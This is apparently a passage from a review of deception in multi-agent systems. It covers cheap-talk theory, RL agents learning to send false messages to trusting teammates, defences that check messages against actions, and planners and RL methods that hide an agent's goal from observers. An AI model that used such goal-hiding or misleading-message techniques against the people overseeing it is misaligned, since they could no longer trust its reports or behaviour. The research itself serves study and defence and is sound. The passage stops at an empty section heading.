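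Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, used a version of this game to argue that stable signals need only be honest on average. In their equilibrium, most beneficiaries signal honestly and a small minority cheat.

*When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?* (Hamblin and Hurd, 2009) used a genetic algorithm to test whether populations would evolve to the equilibrium with a dishonest minority. Random populations were far more likely to evolve to another stable outcome, in which beneficiaries never signal and donors always give up the water. Players also did better in this outcome, because donors gave without being asked and nobody lost fitness by signalling. Hamblin draws the broader lesson that evolution will not necessarily lead a population to an evolutionarily stable strategy.

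## How learning agents come to send misleading messages

Learning agents that exchange messages usually face neither of the penalties that limit bluffing in animal contests. Their messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not directly reduce the sender's payoff, and a receiver typically cannot retaliate against a sender that misled it. The receiver's ability to rely on a message then depends on how closely its interests match the sender's, and a false message can stop working if the receiver is able to change its response.

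### What theory predicts for cheap talk

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed how much information cheap talk can carry, long before anyone trained neural networks to use it. It modelled a sender that knows the state of the world and a receiver that must act on the sender's message. In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number y and loses (y − θ)², so it wants y to match the state. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to exceed the state by a fixed bias b.

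Exact, honest reporting can't last here. If the receiver took every report literally, a sender with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.4 when the state was 0.3. A receiver that learned this would subtract 0.1 from each report, the sender would then add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval.

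The boundaries between the intervals can't be just anywhere. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or senders close to the boundary would switch. With two intervals and a boundary at x, the receiver chooses x/2 after the low message and (1 + x)/2 after the high one. A sender at x wants x + b, which must therefore lie halfway between these two responses:

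x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses either 0.15 or 0.65.

The same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length w, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when

Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since w has to be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

b < 1 / (2N(N − 1))

Two intervals require a bias below 0.25, and three require one below about 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, at most two intervals survive.

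The messages in this equilibrium are vague but not false. The sender uses the low message only when the state is below 0.3, and the receiver's response to each message is right on average. The receiver's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no information, and the sender also does better than it would by staying silent. In this model, the conflict of interest reduces what the receiver learns but does not mislead it.

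Agents may fail to develop even a vague code. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Learning agents that end up with a useless channel may therefore have reached a stable outcome. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling if one side's gain is always the other's loss, but this need not be so if the two sides merely rank the acts in opposite order. That exception allows the rare informative signals that Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found at zero common interest.

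An unreliable channel can carry more information than a reliable one. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two states. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes communication possible when it would be impossible with a reliable messenger. The paper also shows that, for the uniform example above, a little random error can raise welfare at almost every level of bias.

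### Selfish agents that failed to communicate

The first experiments with selfish neural networks produced less communication than this theory allows. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

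In one version, the agents could not see each other's proposals and could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols. Nothing tied the symbols to the hidden proposal, so an agent could have learned to lie about its offer. Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and learned neither to lie nor to inform. They obtained 75% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% when they had no channel. Agents rewarded for the pair's total score did use the symbols, and obtained 99%, compared with 95% without a channel.

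Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also cited Crawford and Sobel as showing that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the result, since two-interval messages are still possible up to a bias of 0.25. Cao and colleagues suggested that communication might also have failed because the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner whose symbols had not matched its proposal.

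Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied a game from full cooperation to full competition. The sender sees its target on a circle and sends a message to the receiver, which picks a point after seeing only that message. The receiver's own target lies a fixed number of degrees, called the bias, further round the circle. Each agent loses more the further the chosen point is from its own target. With a bias of 0° both agents want the same point, and with a bias of 180° every degree one gains is a degree the other loses.

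Standard learning algorithms did produce communication when interests conflicted only in part. The amount of communication shrank as the bias grew and was negligible at 120°. This is plausible given the game's geometry. A receiver with no information ends up 90° from the sender's target on average, while one with full information goes to its own target, which is separated from the sender's by the bias. When the bias exceeds 90°, the sender therefore does better by revealing nothing than by revealing everything. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) likewise predicts meaningful communication in cooperative settings but not in fully competitive ones.

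Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguished manipulation, in which a message changes what the receiver does and benefits only the sender, from communication, which has to benefit both. When they returned to the negotiation game, they found that one negotiator learned to hide its proposal from the other. Like the robots that kept their lamps dark, it suppressed information without sending a false message. With a slight change to the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate.

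### How noise can look like signalling

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signalling", where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from "positive listening", where messages change what the receiver does. Most measures in use at the time could detect only positive signalling. It is therefore risky to conclude that an agent is signalling because its messages vary with its situation, or to call it deceptive because those messages then fail to match what it does.

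Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both choose an action and a table of payoffs determines their rewards. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and each could send the other a free message before acting. To measure positive signalling, the researchers used speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

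SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The measure is zero if the messages are unrelated to the actions, and rises the better the messages predict the actions. In games with four actions per player it reached 0.51, which looks like clear evidence that the agents were announcing their plans.

In 98% of those games, however, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's action. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs while replacing every message with a random one before delivery. Speaker consistency was still 0.49, and it was 0.43 even when they didn't train the part of the network that produced the messages.

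The cause was that one set of layers in the network fed both the action and the message. To choose actions well, these layers had to sort situations by the best action, and the messages picked up some of that sorting by accident, which makes them at most cues rather than signals. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for its messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.12 in the same games and to almost nothing in smaller and larger ones. The receivers had little reason to listen in any case, because they could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoffs.

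Removing the channel is not a reliable test of communication either. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that a channel adds capacity to the agents' networks, which can help them learn even if they never communicate. Lowe and colleagues add that a trained network may fail when its usual input disappears, even if that input carried no information. They prefer to change only the message and measure how much the receiver's behaviour changes.

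That test detects influence, which a misleading message has as much as a helpful one, so it can't establish deception by itself.

### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok came closer to showing deception in the functional sense. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they placed a selfish learner among agents that had already learned to trust one another's messages. They used three tasks on a grid:

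- **Coverage.** Six agents explore a map with obstacles. An agent gets one point whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited.
- **Split coverage.** Six agents start in the left half of a map and get points only for new cells in the right half, which they enter through a single gap.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents in a small warehouse each have their own destination and get a point for every time step they spend there. No two can occupy the same cell.

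Each agent sees only its surroundings and either its own record of visited cells or its own destination. A neural network turns this information into a list of numbers, which the agent sends as a message to others within range. Another network combines the messages, including those that neighbours pass on, and the agent uses the result to choose its move.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a fully cooperative team, in which training strengthened any agent's action that led to more reward for the others.
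2. They replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward, and froze the networks of the rest.
3. In a further experiment, they let the team resume its training with the selfish agent present.

The second step used a modified policy gradient. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, an agent's reward changes only the probability of its own actions. Here the selfish agent adjusted its weights θ in the direction

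g = E[ Σⱼ ∇θ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · A ]

where z stands for what the agents observe and A measures how much better than expected the selfish agent did. The sum runs over the actions aⱼ of every agent j, including its teammates. Their frozen policies πⱼ depend on θ only through the messages that the selfish agent sends. Suppose a teammate turns left and the selfish agent then scores well. The gradient changes the selfish agent's messages so that the teammate becomes more likely to turn left in that situation again.

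The objective has no term for teammates' beliefs and no reward for harming them, so the deception was emergent by the deletion test. But the method gave the selfish agent unusual help. Lazaridou and Baroni note that when agents exchange continuous values, as these did, the channel effectively joins their networks into one larger network. The selfish agent could therefore learn from how its teammates' networks responded to tiny changes in its messages. An agent that could learn only from its own reward would have to discover those responses by trial and error.

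### What the messages did

The average scores with the frozen team were as follows:

| Task | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending | Each teammate, selfish agent silent | Each teammate, selfish agent sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.5 | 103.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 |
| Split coverage | 27.6 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| Path planning | 17.8 | 37.7 | 28.0 | 8.9 |

The selfish agent scored 128% higher in coverage, 229% higher in split coverage and 112% higher in path planning when it could send messages. Without messages, it did worse than its teammates in every task, so selfishness alone gave it no advantage.

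In split coverage, the messages moved points from the team to the selfish agent, and the combined score of all six agents was about 265 whether it sent messages or not. But in path planning, the selfish agent gained about 20 points while each of its 15 teammates lost about 19, so the group's total fell from 438 to 171.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message, using 50,000 examples from cooperative agents. Cooperative agents' messages decoded into roughly what those agents had seen, but the selfish agent's messages decoded into false maps of the cells it had visited or, in path planning, a false destination.

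The decoder and the teammates had learned only the cooperative agents' code, so if the selfish agent used a different one, both were liable to misread its messages in a similar way. Blumenkamp and Prorok also decoded the combined information that each teammate used to choose its moves. When the selfish agent sent messages, the teammates' information about which cells the team had covered became false. A teammate that mistakes unvisited cells for visited ones has less reason to go there, which leaves more of them for the selfish agent.

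Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested whether the conflict of interest was necessary. They put the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided map and its teammates in the other, but let messages cross between the halves. The selfish agent learned to cover its own half, and its messages did not affect any agent's score. It learned to mislead only when it competed with its teammates for the same cells.

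These results fit the functional definition of deception well. The receivers responded wrongly, the sender benefited, and training strengthened the messages because of that benefit. The evidence is more direct than it is for the food-seeking robots, where nobody measured what a sender gained from a misleading light. The results show less clearly how much of the effect came from the specific false content, because the main comparison was between misleading messages and silence. Random messages might also have disrupted the team, though probably with less benefit to the sender.

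### Why frozen receivers matter

When the team resumed training, the deception stopped working. The teammates' average score rose from 45.6 to 60.8 in coverage, from 34.8 to 50.8 in split coverage and from 8.9 to 27.1 in path planning. These scores are close to the cooperative team's original ones. The selfish agent's scores fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, lower than when it sent no messages to the frozen team.

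Freezing the team made deception an ordinary optimisation problem. Garrido-Merchán explains that a learner can correctly treat other agents as part of its environment as long as they don't change. The selfish agent faced a fixed rule linking messages to its teammates' moves, so it only had to find the messages that produced the moves it wanted. Its lies could not lose their effect through overuse, because the teammates could not learn from being misled. Freezing them was an extreme form of the delay that Noble created by making receivers adapt at a tenth of the usual rate.

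Suppose the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's example is frozen and always chooses the number that the sender reports. A sender with a bias of 0.1 then adds 0.1 to every report and gets exactly what it wants (if reports can go slightly above 1). The receiver loses 0.01 each time, less than the 0.031 it loses on average in the two-interval equilibrium, because a small, constant exaggeration does less damage than a vague message. Naive trust is therefore not always the worse option for a receiver, but it was much more harmful in the grid tasks, where the selfish agent wanted its teammates to leave the contested cells to it.

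Exaggeration can persist even when receivers are not completely naive. Blume and colleagues describe work by Navin Kartik and others on senders that exaggerate because some receivers are credulous or because lying carries a penalty. If the state that the senders report on has no upper limit, their exaggerated reports still reveal it fully in some equilibria.

Garrido-Merchán argues that a code that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, and that no network design can overcome the limit on the number of intervals. Both claims hold only if both sides keep learning until neither can improve. The frozen team had stopped learning well short of that point, and the selfish agent's messages changed the team's behaviour in great detail despite the sharp conflict of interest. The same could happen to any system trained on honest messages and then deployed with fixed weights.

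The retraining result has a similar limitation. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides simultaneously to future work, so the team only had to cope with one set of messages that the selfish agent had already learned. If the selfish agent had kept adapting, it might have found new ways to mislead the team, or the team might have ended up ignoring it.

Learning can also make receivers vulnerable. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, reviews methods that let agents add to the reward others receive from the environment. These methods help agents cooperate where selfishness would leave everyone worse off, but most of the research assumes that the agents are alike. Chelărescu warns that a competitor in the group could use such rewards to train others into behaviour that harms them. The review presents this as a risk, not an experimental finding. This deception would last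 longer than a false message because the victim's own learning would maintain the mistake.

### Checking messages against actions

Retraining a team whenever a member turns selfish is slow, so Piazza and Behzadan looked for a defence that doesn't require it. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), they use Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task and compare what an agent reports with what it then does.

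Each agent has to send its observation in a readable form. The receiver feeds the reported observation into its own policy to see what it would do in that situation, then watches what the sender does. If the sender's move is much worse than the receiver's choice, judged by the reported observation, the receiver counts the move as inconsistent. Every agent starts with full trust in the others, lowers it after inconsistent moves and raises it after consistent ones. The level of trust determines how likely the receiver is to use the next message.

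Theory of mind means representing what another agent believes, wants or will infer. This defence needs only a limited form of it. The receiver works out what it would do in the sender's place, which works because all the cooperative agents share the same policy.

Piazza and Behzadan tested the trust-based defence with one selfish agent and three cooperative ones. They compared it with a filter that had learned what cooperative messages normally look like and rejected unusual ones. With the original team, both defences gave similar coverage. They then retrained the team alongside the selfish agent. Retraining changed the cooperative agents' messages, so the filter rejected many of them as unusual and stopped being useful, while the trust-based defence worked as well as before.

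It also made mistakes, and distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the selfish one. Its accuracy improved during an episode as the receivers saw more moves, so a deceiver is most likely to succeed early on. Piazza and Behzadan separately made the selfish agent send correct messages. The team then did about as well as when that agent sent none, which indicates that the false messages caused most of the damage, not just the presence of a selfish competitor.

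The defence depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. Agents must be able to see one another's moves, and Piazza and Behzadan assume that a trusted third party can confirm where each agent is. The selfish agent had also learned its messages before the defence existed, so it had no chance to adapt. An agent trained against the defence might learn to match its moves to its false reports. It would then have to move as a cooperative agent would if those reports were true, which could take it away from the cells it wanted to cover and lower its score, even though the messages themselves would still carry no penalty.

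## How planners choose paths that hide a goal

Piazza and Behzadan's defence against false messages works only if an agent's movements reveal what it is really doing. But movements can also mislead, and researchers have written planners that choose misleading routes. This deception is specified in the planner's objective, which refers to what an observer will infer. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* gives the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five destinations while someone watches, ready to send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy can't hide its position, so it needs a route that keeps the observer unsure or mistaken about its destination for as long as possible.

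### How an observer infers a destination

To choose such a route, a planner needs a model of the observer. The usual one is cost-based goal recognition, which assumes that agents prefer cheap routes. For each candidate goal *g*, the observer works out how much more the agent will have spent by the time it reaches *g* than if it had gone there directly:

Δ(g) = C + d(n, g) − d(s, g)

Here *s* is the start, *n* is the agent's current position, C is the cost of its path so far, and d is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. The more wasteful the path would be as a way of reaching a goal, the less likely the observer thinks that goal is. If all goals were equally likely at the start, each now has the probability

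P(g) = e^(−βΔ(g)) / Σ e^(−βΔ(g′))

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. The rationality parameter β determines how strongly a detour counts against a goal.

C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The observer's conclusion depends on where the agent started and where it is now, but not on how it got there. Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that the ranking of goals is also independent of the route taken under any formula that gives a goal with a lower Δ a higher probability. An observer who knows the map, the start and the candidate goals can therefore work out the most likely goal for every location before the agent sets off.

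Both papers appeared in 2017 and build on earlier work by Ramirez and Geffner, who used e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) where these papers use e^(−βΔ). The earlier formula ranks the goals in the same order but gives less extreme probabilities.

### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer considers the real goal more probable than any other, and deceptive otherwise, so ties count as deceptive. An agent can therefore deceive by keeping its goal ambiguous, which they call "hiding the real", or by making a decoy goal look more probable, which they call "showing the false". Every path eventually becomes truthful, because the observer sees the agent stop at its goal. The last deceptive point is the last position before the path becomes truthful for good.

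To compare paths, Masters and Sardina measure how much of the necessary journey from the start *s* to the real goal *g* the agent has completed by that point, *n*. They calculate this as d(s, g) − d(n, g). Counting steps instead would favour an agent that circled a decoy goal, which prolongs the deception without bringing the agent closer to the real goal.

There is a limit to how close the agent can get before it gives itself away. Let *a* be the cost of the cheapest route from the start to the real goal, *b* the cost from the start to the decoy goal, and *c* the cost between the two goals. Suppose the agent is at a distance *x* from the real goal. Its position is deceptive only if Δ is no higher for the decoy goal than for the real one:

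d(n, decoy) − b ≤ x − a

If moves cost the same in both directions, the agent must be at least *c* − *x* from the decoy goal, since otherwise a route through its position would connect the two goals for less than *c*. A deceptive position therefore requires c − x − b ≤ x − a, or

x ≥ (c + a − b) / 2

Within this radius, the real goal must look most likely, whatever the agent's route and the value of β. If there are several decoy goals, the smallest radius is the limit. Masters and Sardiña extend the framework from grids and networks to continuous space in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*.

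The radius depends on how the goals are arranged. If the real goal lies on the optimal route to the decoy goal, then *b* = *a* + *c* and the radius is zero, so the agent can mislead the observer until it arrives. If the decoy goal lies on the optimal route to the real goal, the radius is *c*, and the agent reveals its destination as soon as it passes the decoy goal.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right on an open grid, and each step adds 1 to the length of its path. It starts at (0, 0), its real goal is at (4, 8) and the decoy goal is at (−4, 8). Both goals are 12 steps from the start and 8 steps from each other, so the radius is (8 + 12 − 12) / 2 = 4.

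The agent can go straight up to (0, 8) and then turn right. Both goals remain equally probable all the way up, and the last deceptive point is (0, 8), 8 steps into the path. This is one of 495 shortest paths to the real goal, each 12 steps long, and the only one that stays deceptive for so long. On the others, the agent moves right earlier, which makes the real goal look more probable.

If the agent goes on to (−1, 8) before turning back, the path takes 14 steps, two more than necessary. At (−1, 8) it has taken 9 steps and is 3 steps from the decoy goal and 5 from the real one. Δ is then 0 for the decoy goal and 2 for the real goal. With β = 1, the probability of the decoy goal is

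1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88

With Ramirez and Geffner's version of the formula, it would be about 0.81. The detour makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal but doesn't extend the deception, because the last deceptive point is still (0, 8), which the agent passes again on its way back.

The same two extra steps mislead more if the detour starts at the beginning. If the agent moves one step left and then straight up, the decoy goal has a probability of 0.88 during the whole climb. The last deceptive point doesn't capture this difference. Masters and Sardina distinguish how far along a path the deception lasts, how few of its steps are truthful and how strongly each step misleads, but they leave a full treatment of strength to later work.

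The example also shows a weakness of the observer model. Suppose the agent walks to the decoy goal and then heads right, for a total of 20 steps. Two steps past the decoy goal, at (−2, 8), the formula still gives the decoy goal a probability of 0.98. Masters and Sardina point out that a human observer would realise something was wrong as soon as the agent failed to stop.

### How well the planned paths worked

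Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 problems based on video-game maps, each with three additional candidate goals. The simplest strategy went to the decoy goal first. The other three aimed for a point at the edge of the radius and went from there to the real goal. They checked how many paths were deceptive at several points before the radius:

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
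|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, for comparison | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Edge of the radius first | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Edge first, favouring the decoy goal's side | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Edge first, excluding truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Excluding truthful steps made paths deceptive all the way to the radius and only about 15% longer than the shortest path, whereas going to the decoy goal first made them 74% longer. The planner took about 700 times as long to find paths without truthful steps as it did to find paths that only aimed for the edge of the radius. It spent most of this time calculating probabilities during the search, which a map prepared in advance would avoid.

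The percentages depend on the same kind of observer that the planner was designed to mislead, so they show that the planner met its objective, but not that it would mislead other kinds of observer. Even the shortest paths were deceptive in 78% of cases a tenth of the way to the radius. The planner chose those paths without considering the observer, so they were not deceptive signals in the functional sense.

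### Paths that mislead people

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, tested planned deception on people. Their planner uses the exponential formula with β = 1 and assumes the observer expects the robot to move in a straight line at a constant speed.

They began by asking six people to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot on a screen. In 67% of cases, participants exaggerated the robot's movement towards a wrong goal. They switched between suggesting the real goal and suggesting another in 14% of cases, and kept the path ambiguous in about 5%. Dragan and colleagues reproduced these strategies by giving the planner different objectives:

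- **Exaggerating** maximises the probability of the decoy goal over the whole path.
- **Switching** maximises the probability of the decoy goal and the real goal in turn.
- **Ambiguous** minimises the difference between the two probabilities.

These objectives count every moment of the path, so the exaggerating planner can do better by moving towards the decoy goal early, as the agent in the grid example does when it steps left at the start.

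In one study, 313 people each watched part of a path and guessed where the robot was going. The exaggerating path misled them most, followed by the ambiguous one and then the switching one. The model correctly predicted that exaggeration would mislead people more than the other two, but people did not always respond as it predicted. Although the ambiguous path ran straight up the middle, a surprisingly large number of viewers were very confident that the robot was heading for one particular goal.

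In another study, with 234 people, the path that best hid the goal near the end was drawn by a participant and had the robot hover around the wrong goal. The planner's path was smoother and revealed the turn sooner, and by the last test point 65% of viewers had identified the real goal. A planner can therefore miss ways of misleading people that its model of the observer or its method of drawing paths doesn't cover.

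The exaggerated path also misled people when a robot arm reached for one of two bottles. Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game against the arm, trying to take the bottle before the robot reached it. Seven thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the others, three thought its odd movement came from the arm's mechanics and two thought a programmer had scripted it. Participants trusted the robot less afterwards but considered it a better opponent.

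Exaggeration becomes less useful when the same observer sees it repeatedly. If there are only two goals and the robot always suggests the wrong one, the observer can learn to choose the other. If the robot misleads with probability *p*, an observer who trusts its movements is right with probability 1 − *p*, and one who always chooses the other goal is right with probability *p*. The robot's safest choice is therefore *p* = ½, which makes both strategies right half the time.

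Dragan and colleagues tested this over six rounds with 51 people, who saw the real goal after each guess. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, but by the last round the ambiguous path was more effective. A robot that began with an exaggerated path and then mixed misleading and honest ones did best overall. But it misled people in four of the six rounds, so the test doesn't show how an even mixture would perform over a longer series.

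### Plans that keep several goals possible

A planner has more ways to hide a goal if the observer can't see everything the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a port that has to load a sensitive crate and also take delivery of new cargo. An observer knows what was in the port at the start, but informants report only that workers loaded something or that cargo arrived. If the port loads the crate first, the observer can work out which one it was from what remains. Taking delivery first prevents this and requires no extra actions.

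In this framework, the observer keeps a list of every situation that fits the reports so far. After each new report, it considers every action that was possible in each of those situations and keeps the outcomes that would have produced the report. A plan is *k*-ambiguous if at least *k* of the candidate goals are still possible at the end. This is information suppression, because the plan doesn't have to make any false goal look likely. *k*-ambiguity guarantees nothing about probabilities, so the observer may still have good reasons to favour one of the remaining goals.

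Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer knows the candidate goals and the agent's possible actions, but receives the reports only after the agent has finished. They also allow for an observer who knows the planning algorithm and reruns it to see which goal would have led to the same reports. To guard against this, the planner chooses *k* goals, including the real one, and picks one of them at random to plan for. It finds a sequence of reports that fits all *k* goals, then looks for a plan that produces the same sequence but reaches the real goal. Masters and Sardina, by contrast, assume an observer who doesn't suspect deception.

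This protection isn't always available, because there may be no plan that keeps the chosen goals possible. The planner then has to try other goals or accept a lower *k*. The memory needed for the search can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, presents ways to hide goals in planning problems that don't involve movement.

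### Several observers at once

An agent may want to reveal its goal to one observer and hide it from another, like a footballer whose feint fools an opponent but not a teammate. This is possible only if the observers differ in what they see or know. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that collects two packages from two factories. Each factory has two packages in stock, so the truck could collect any of six pairs. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, while a hostile one knows only that the truck loaded a package.

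If the truck takes both packages from the same factory, the friendly observer can identify the pair, but all six pairs remain possible for the hostile observer. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the success of a plan as

(goals possible for the hostile observer − goals possible for the friendly one) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of candidate goals. This plan gets the highest possible score, (6 − 1) / 5 = 1. If the truck took one package from each factory, four pairs would remain possible for the friendly observer, and the score would be only 0.4. The planner has to know exactly what each observer can detect, and if both start with the same knowledge and receive the same information, the score is always zero.

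Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply a similar idea to robots whose observers can each see only part of an area. Each observer has a motive between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The planner scores how clearly the visible part of a path reveals the real goal. The score is an average of the goal's probability under the exponential formula, with more weight on earlier moments. The planner tries to make this score high for friendly observers and low for hostile ones. It can lower the score for a hostile observer by heading for a decoy goal or by staying out of that observer's sight.

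In one test, a friendly and a hostile observer had overlapping views of the area in front of the goals. A straight path scored 0.438 for both. A path that used a decoy goal scored 0.539 for the friendly observer and 0.294 for the hostile one, while a path that avoided the hostile observer's view scored 0.540 and 0. The last score is zero because the method, by convention, gives the real goal a probability of zero if an observer sees nothing, though in reality such an observer could still guess and would sometimes be right.

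The planner had more trouble when a weakly friendly observer could see everything that a strongly hostile one saw, because the robot could not mislead its opponent in that area without misleading its ally too. The decoy path lowered the score from 0.431 to 0.368 for the hostile observer and from 0.442 to 0.369 for the friendly one. Yammanuru and colleagues also assume that the planner knows each observer's motive and field of view, and that neither changes.

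### Replanning along the way

Most of these planners work out a whole path in advance and have to start again if the map or the goals change. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, use receding-horizon planning instead, in which the agent plans only a few moves at a time:

1. The agent lists the possible sequences of its next few moves, for example all sequences of three moves.
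2. It gives each sequence a cost, which is lower if the moves bring it closer to the real goal or to a decoy goal.
3. It chooses a sequence at random, with cheaper ones more likely.
4. It makes some or all of the moves, updates its information and repeats the process.

The probability of choosing a sequence A with cost C(A) is

P(A) = e^(−λC(A)) / Σ e^(−λC(A′))

where a higher λ makes the choice less random. The agent gradually gives less weight to the decoy goal and more to the real one. Because it keeps replanning, it can also respond to a decoy goal that moves. In simulations of ambiguous paths, the agent kept itself about equally far from a fixed real goal and a moving decoy goal before turning to the real one. In one simple example with little randomness, its paths also closely followed the path of a planner that had optimised the whole route.

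However, a cost-based observer doesn't necessarily assign equal probabilities to two goals that are equally far from the agent. Suppose an agent starts 12 steps from the real goal and 16 from the decoy, and reaches a point equally far from both. It has made four more steps of progress towards the decoy than towards the real goal, so the observer gives the decoy a probability of 0.98 if β = 1. The path is still deceptive, but hardly ambiguous. Fang and colleagues measured the paths' distances and directions, but did not test whether the paths misled human observers.

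The method also works for teams. In one simulation, two agents shared a limited budget for detours, and the agent that could move more cheaply made the larger ones. In another, based on volleyball, three of four runners threatened one side of the court while the fourth kept open a route to the side where the attack would really come. The planner adds a penalty of

12(F − 3)² + 12(T − 1)²

where F is the number of runners on the false side and T the number on the true side. An even split of two and two, for example, adds 24. The penalty doesn't specify which runner goes where, so any of them can take either part.

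Planning jointly for a team can take far more computation than planning for each agent separately. With four possible moves and a horizon of three, one agent has 64 sequences to consider. Four agents that plan separately have 256 in total, but if plans are scored on what the agents do together, there are nearly 17 million combinations. Fang and colleagues suggest discarding unpromising sequences early. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler instead train agents to hide their goals, partly because existing planners assume complete information about the surroundings.

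In Fang and colleagues' model, the observer is passive and expects every agent to take an optimal path. Real blockers who had seen the volleyball team's split a few times could guard the side with one runner. Some observer models do allow for suspicious behaviour. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes one that lowers its confidence in its conclusions when an agent's path looks irrational.

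## How learning agents hide goals from adaptive observers

The planners that choose misleading paths need a map because they compare routes before the agent moves. A learning agent may have no map and learn the value of its actions only by trying them. It can still estimate what its movements reveal about its goal if it learns a Q-function for each candidate goal. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards.

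### An observer's belief from learned values

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, used Q-functions to hide which of several rewards an agent is pursuing. The agent has one Q-function for its real reward and one for each decoy reward, such as the reward for reaching a different place. For each candidate reward *r*, it adds up how far its actions so far have fallen short of the best ones:

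D(r) = Σ [Q_r(s, a) − max Q_r(s, a′)]

The maximum covers all actions *a′* available in that state. D(r) is zero if every action the agent took was the best for *r*, and negative otherwise. If each step on a grid costs 1 and the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones, D(r) is the planners' cost difference Δ with a minus sign. The agent then estimates the observer's belief, P(r), with the planners' exponential formula, using D(r) in place of −βΔ.

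Before each move, the agent works out what the belief would be after each possible action and calculates its entropy:

H = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

It considers only actions that bring it closer to its real reward, and picks the one with the highest entropy.

In the earlier grid example, the agent is at (0, 0), the real goal is at (4, 8) and the decoy is at (−4, 8). A step up is optimal for both goals, so each keeps a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. A step right is optimal for the real goal but adds two steps to the route to the decoy, so the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12 and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. The agent therefore goes up. A step left would make the observer fairly sure of the wrong goal, but the entropy would still be 0.53 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the observer's guess is correct. This method, which Liu and colleagues call the ambiguity model,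 hides the real goal without promoting a decoy.

An agent that tries to keep several decoys plausible at once may zigzag between them. To prevent this, the model drops a decoy from the calculation once the agent's next move would lead away from it.

Liu and colleagues also built an "irrationality" model, which rewards the agent for behaving in ways that make little sense for any candidate goal. A weight sets how much this reward counts relative to making progress.

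### Results with algorithms and people

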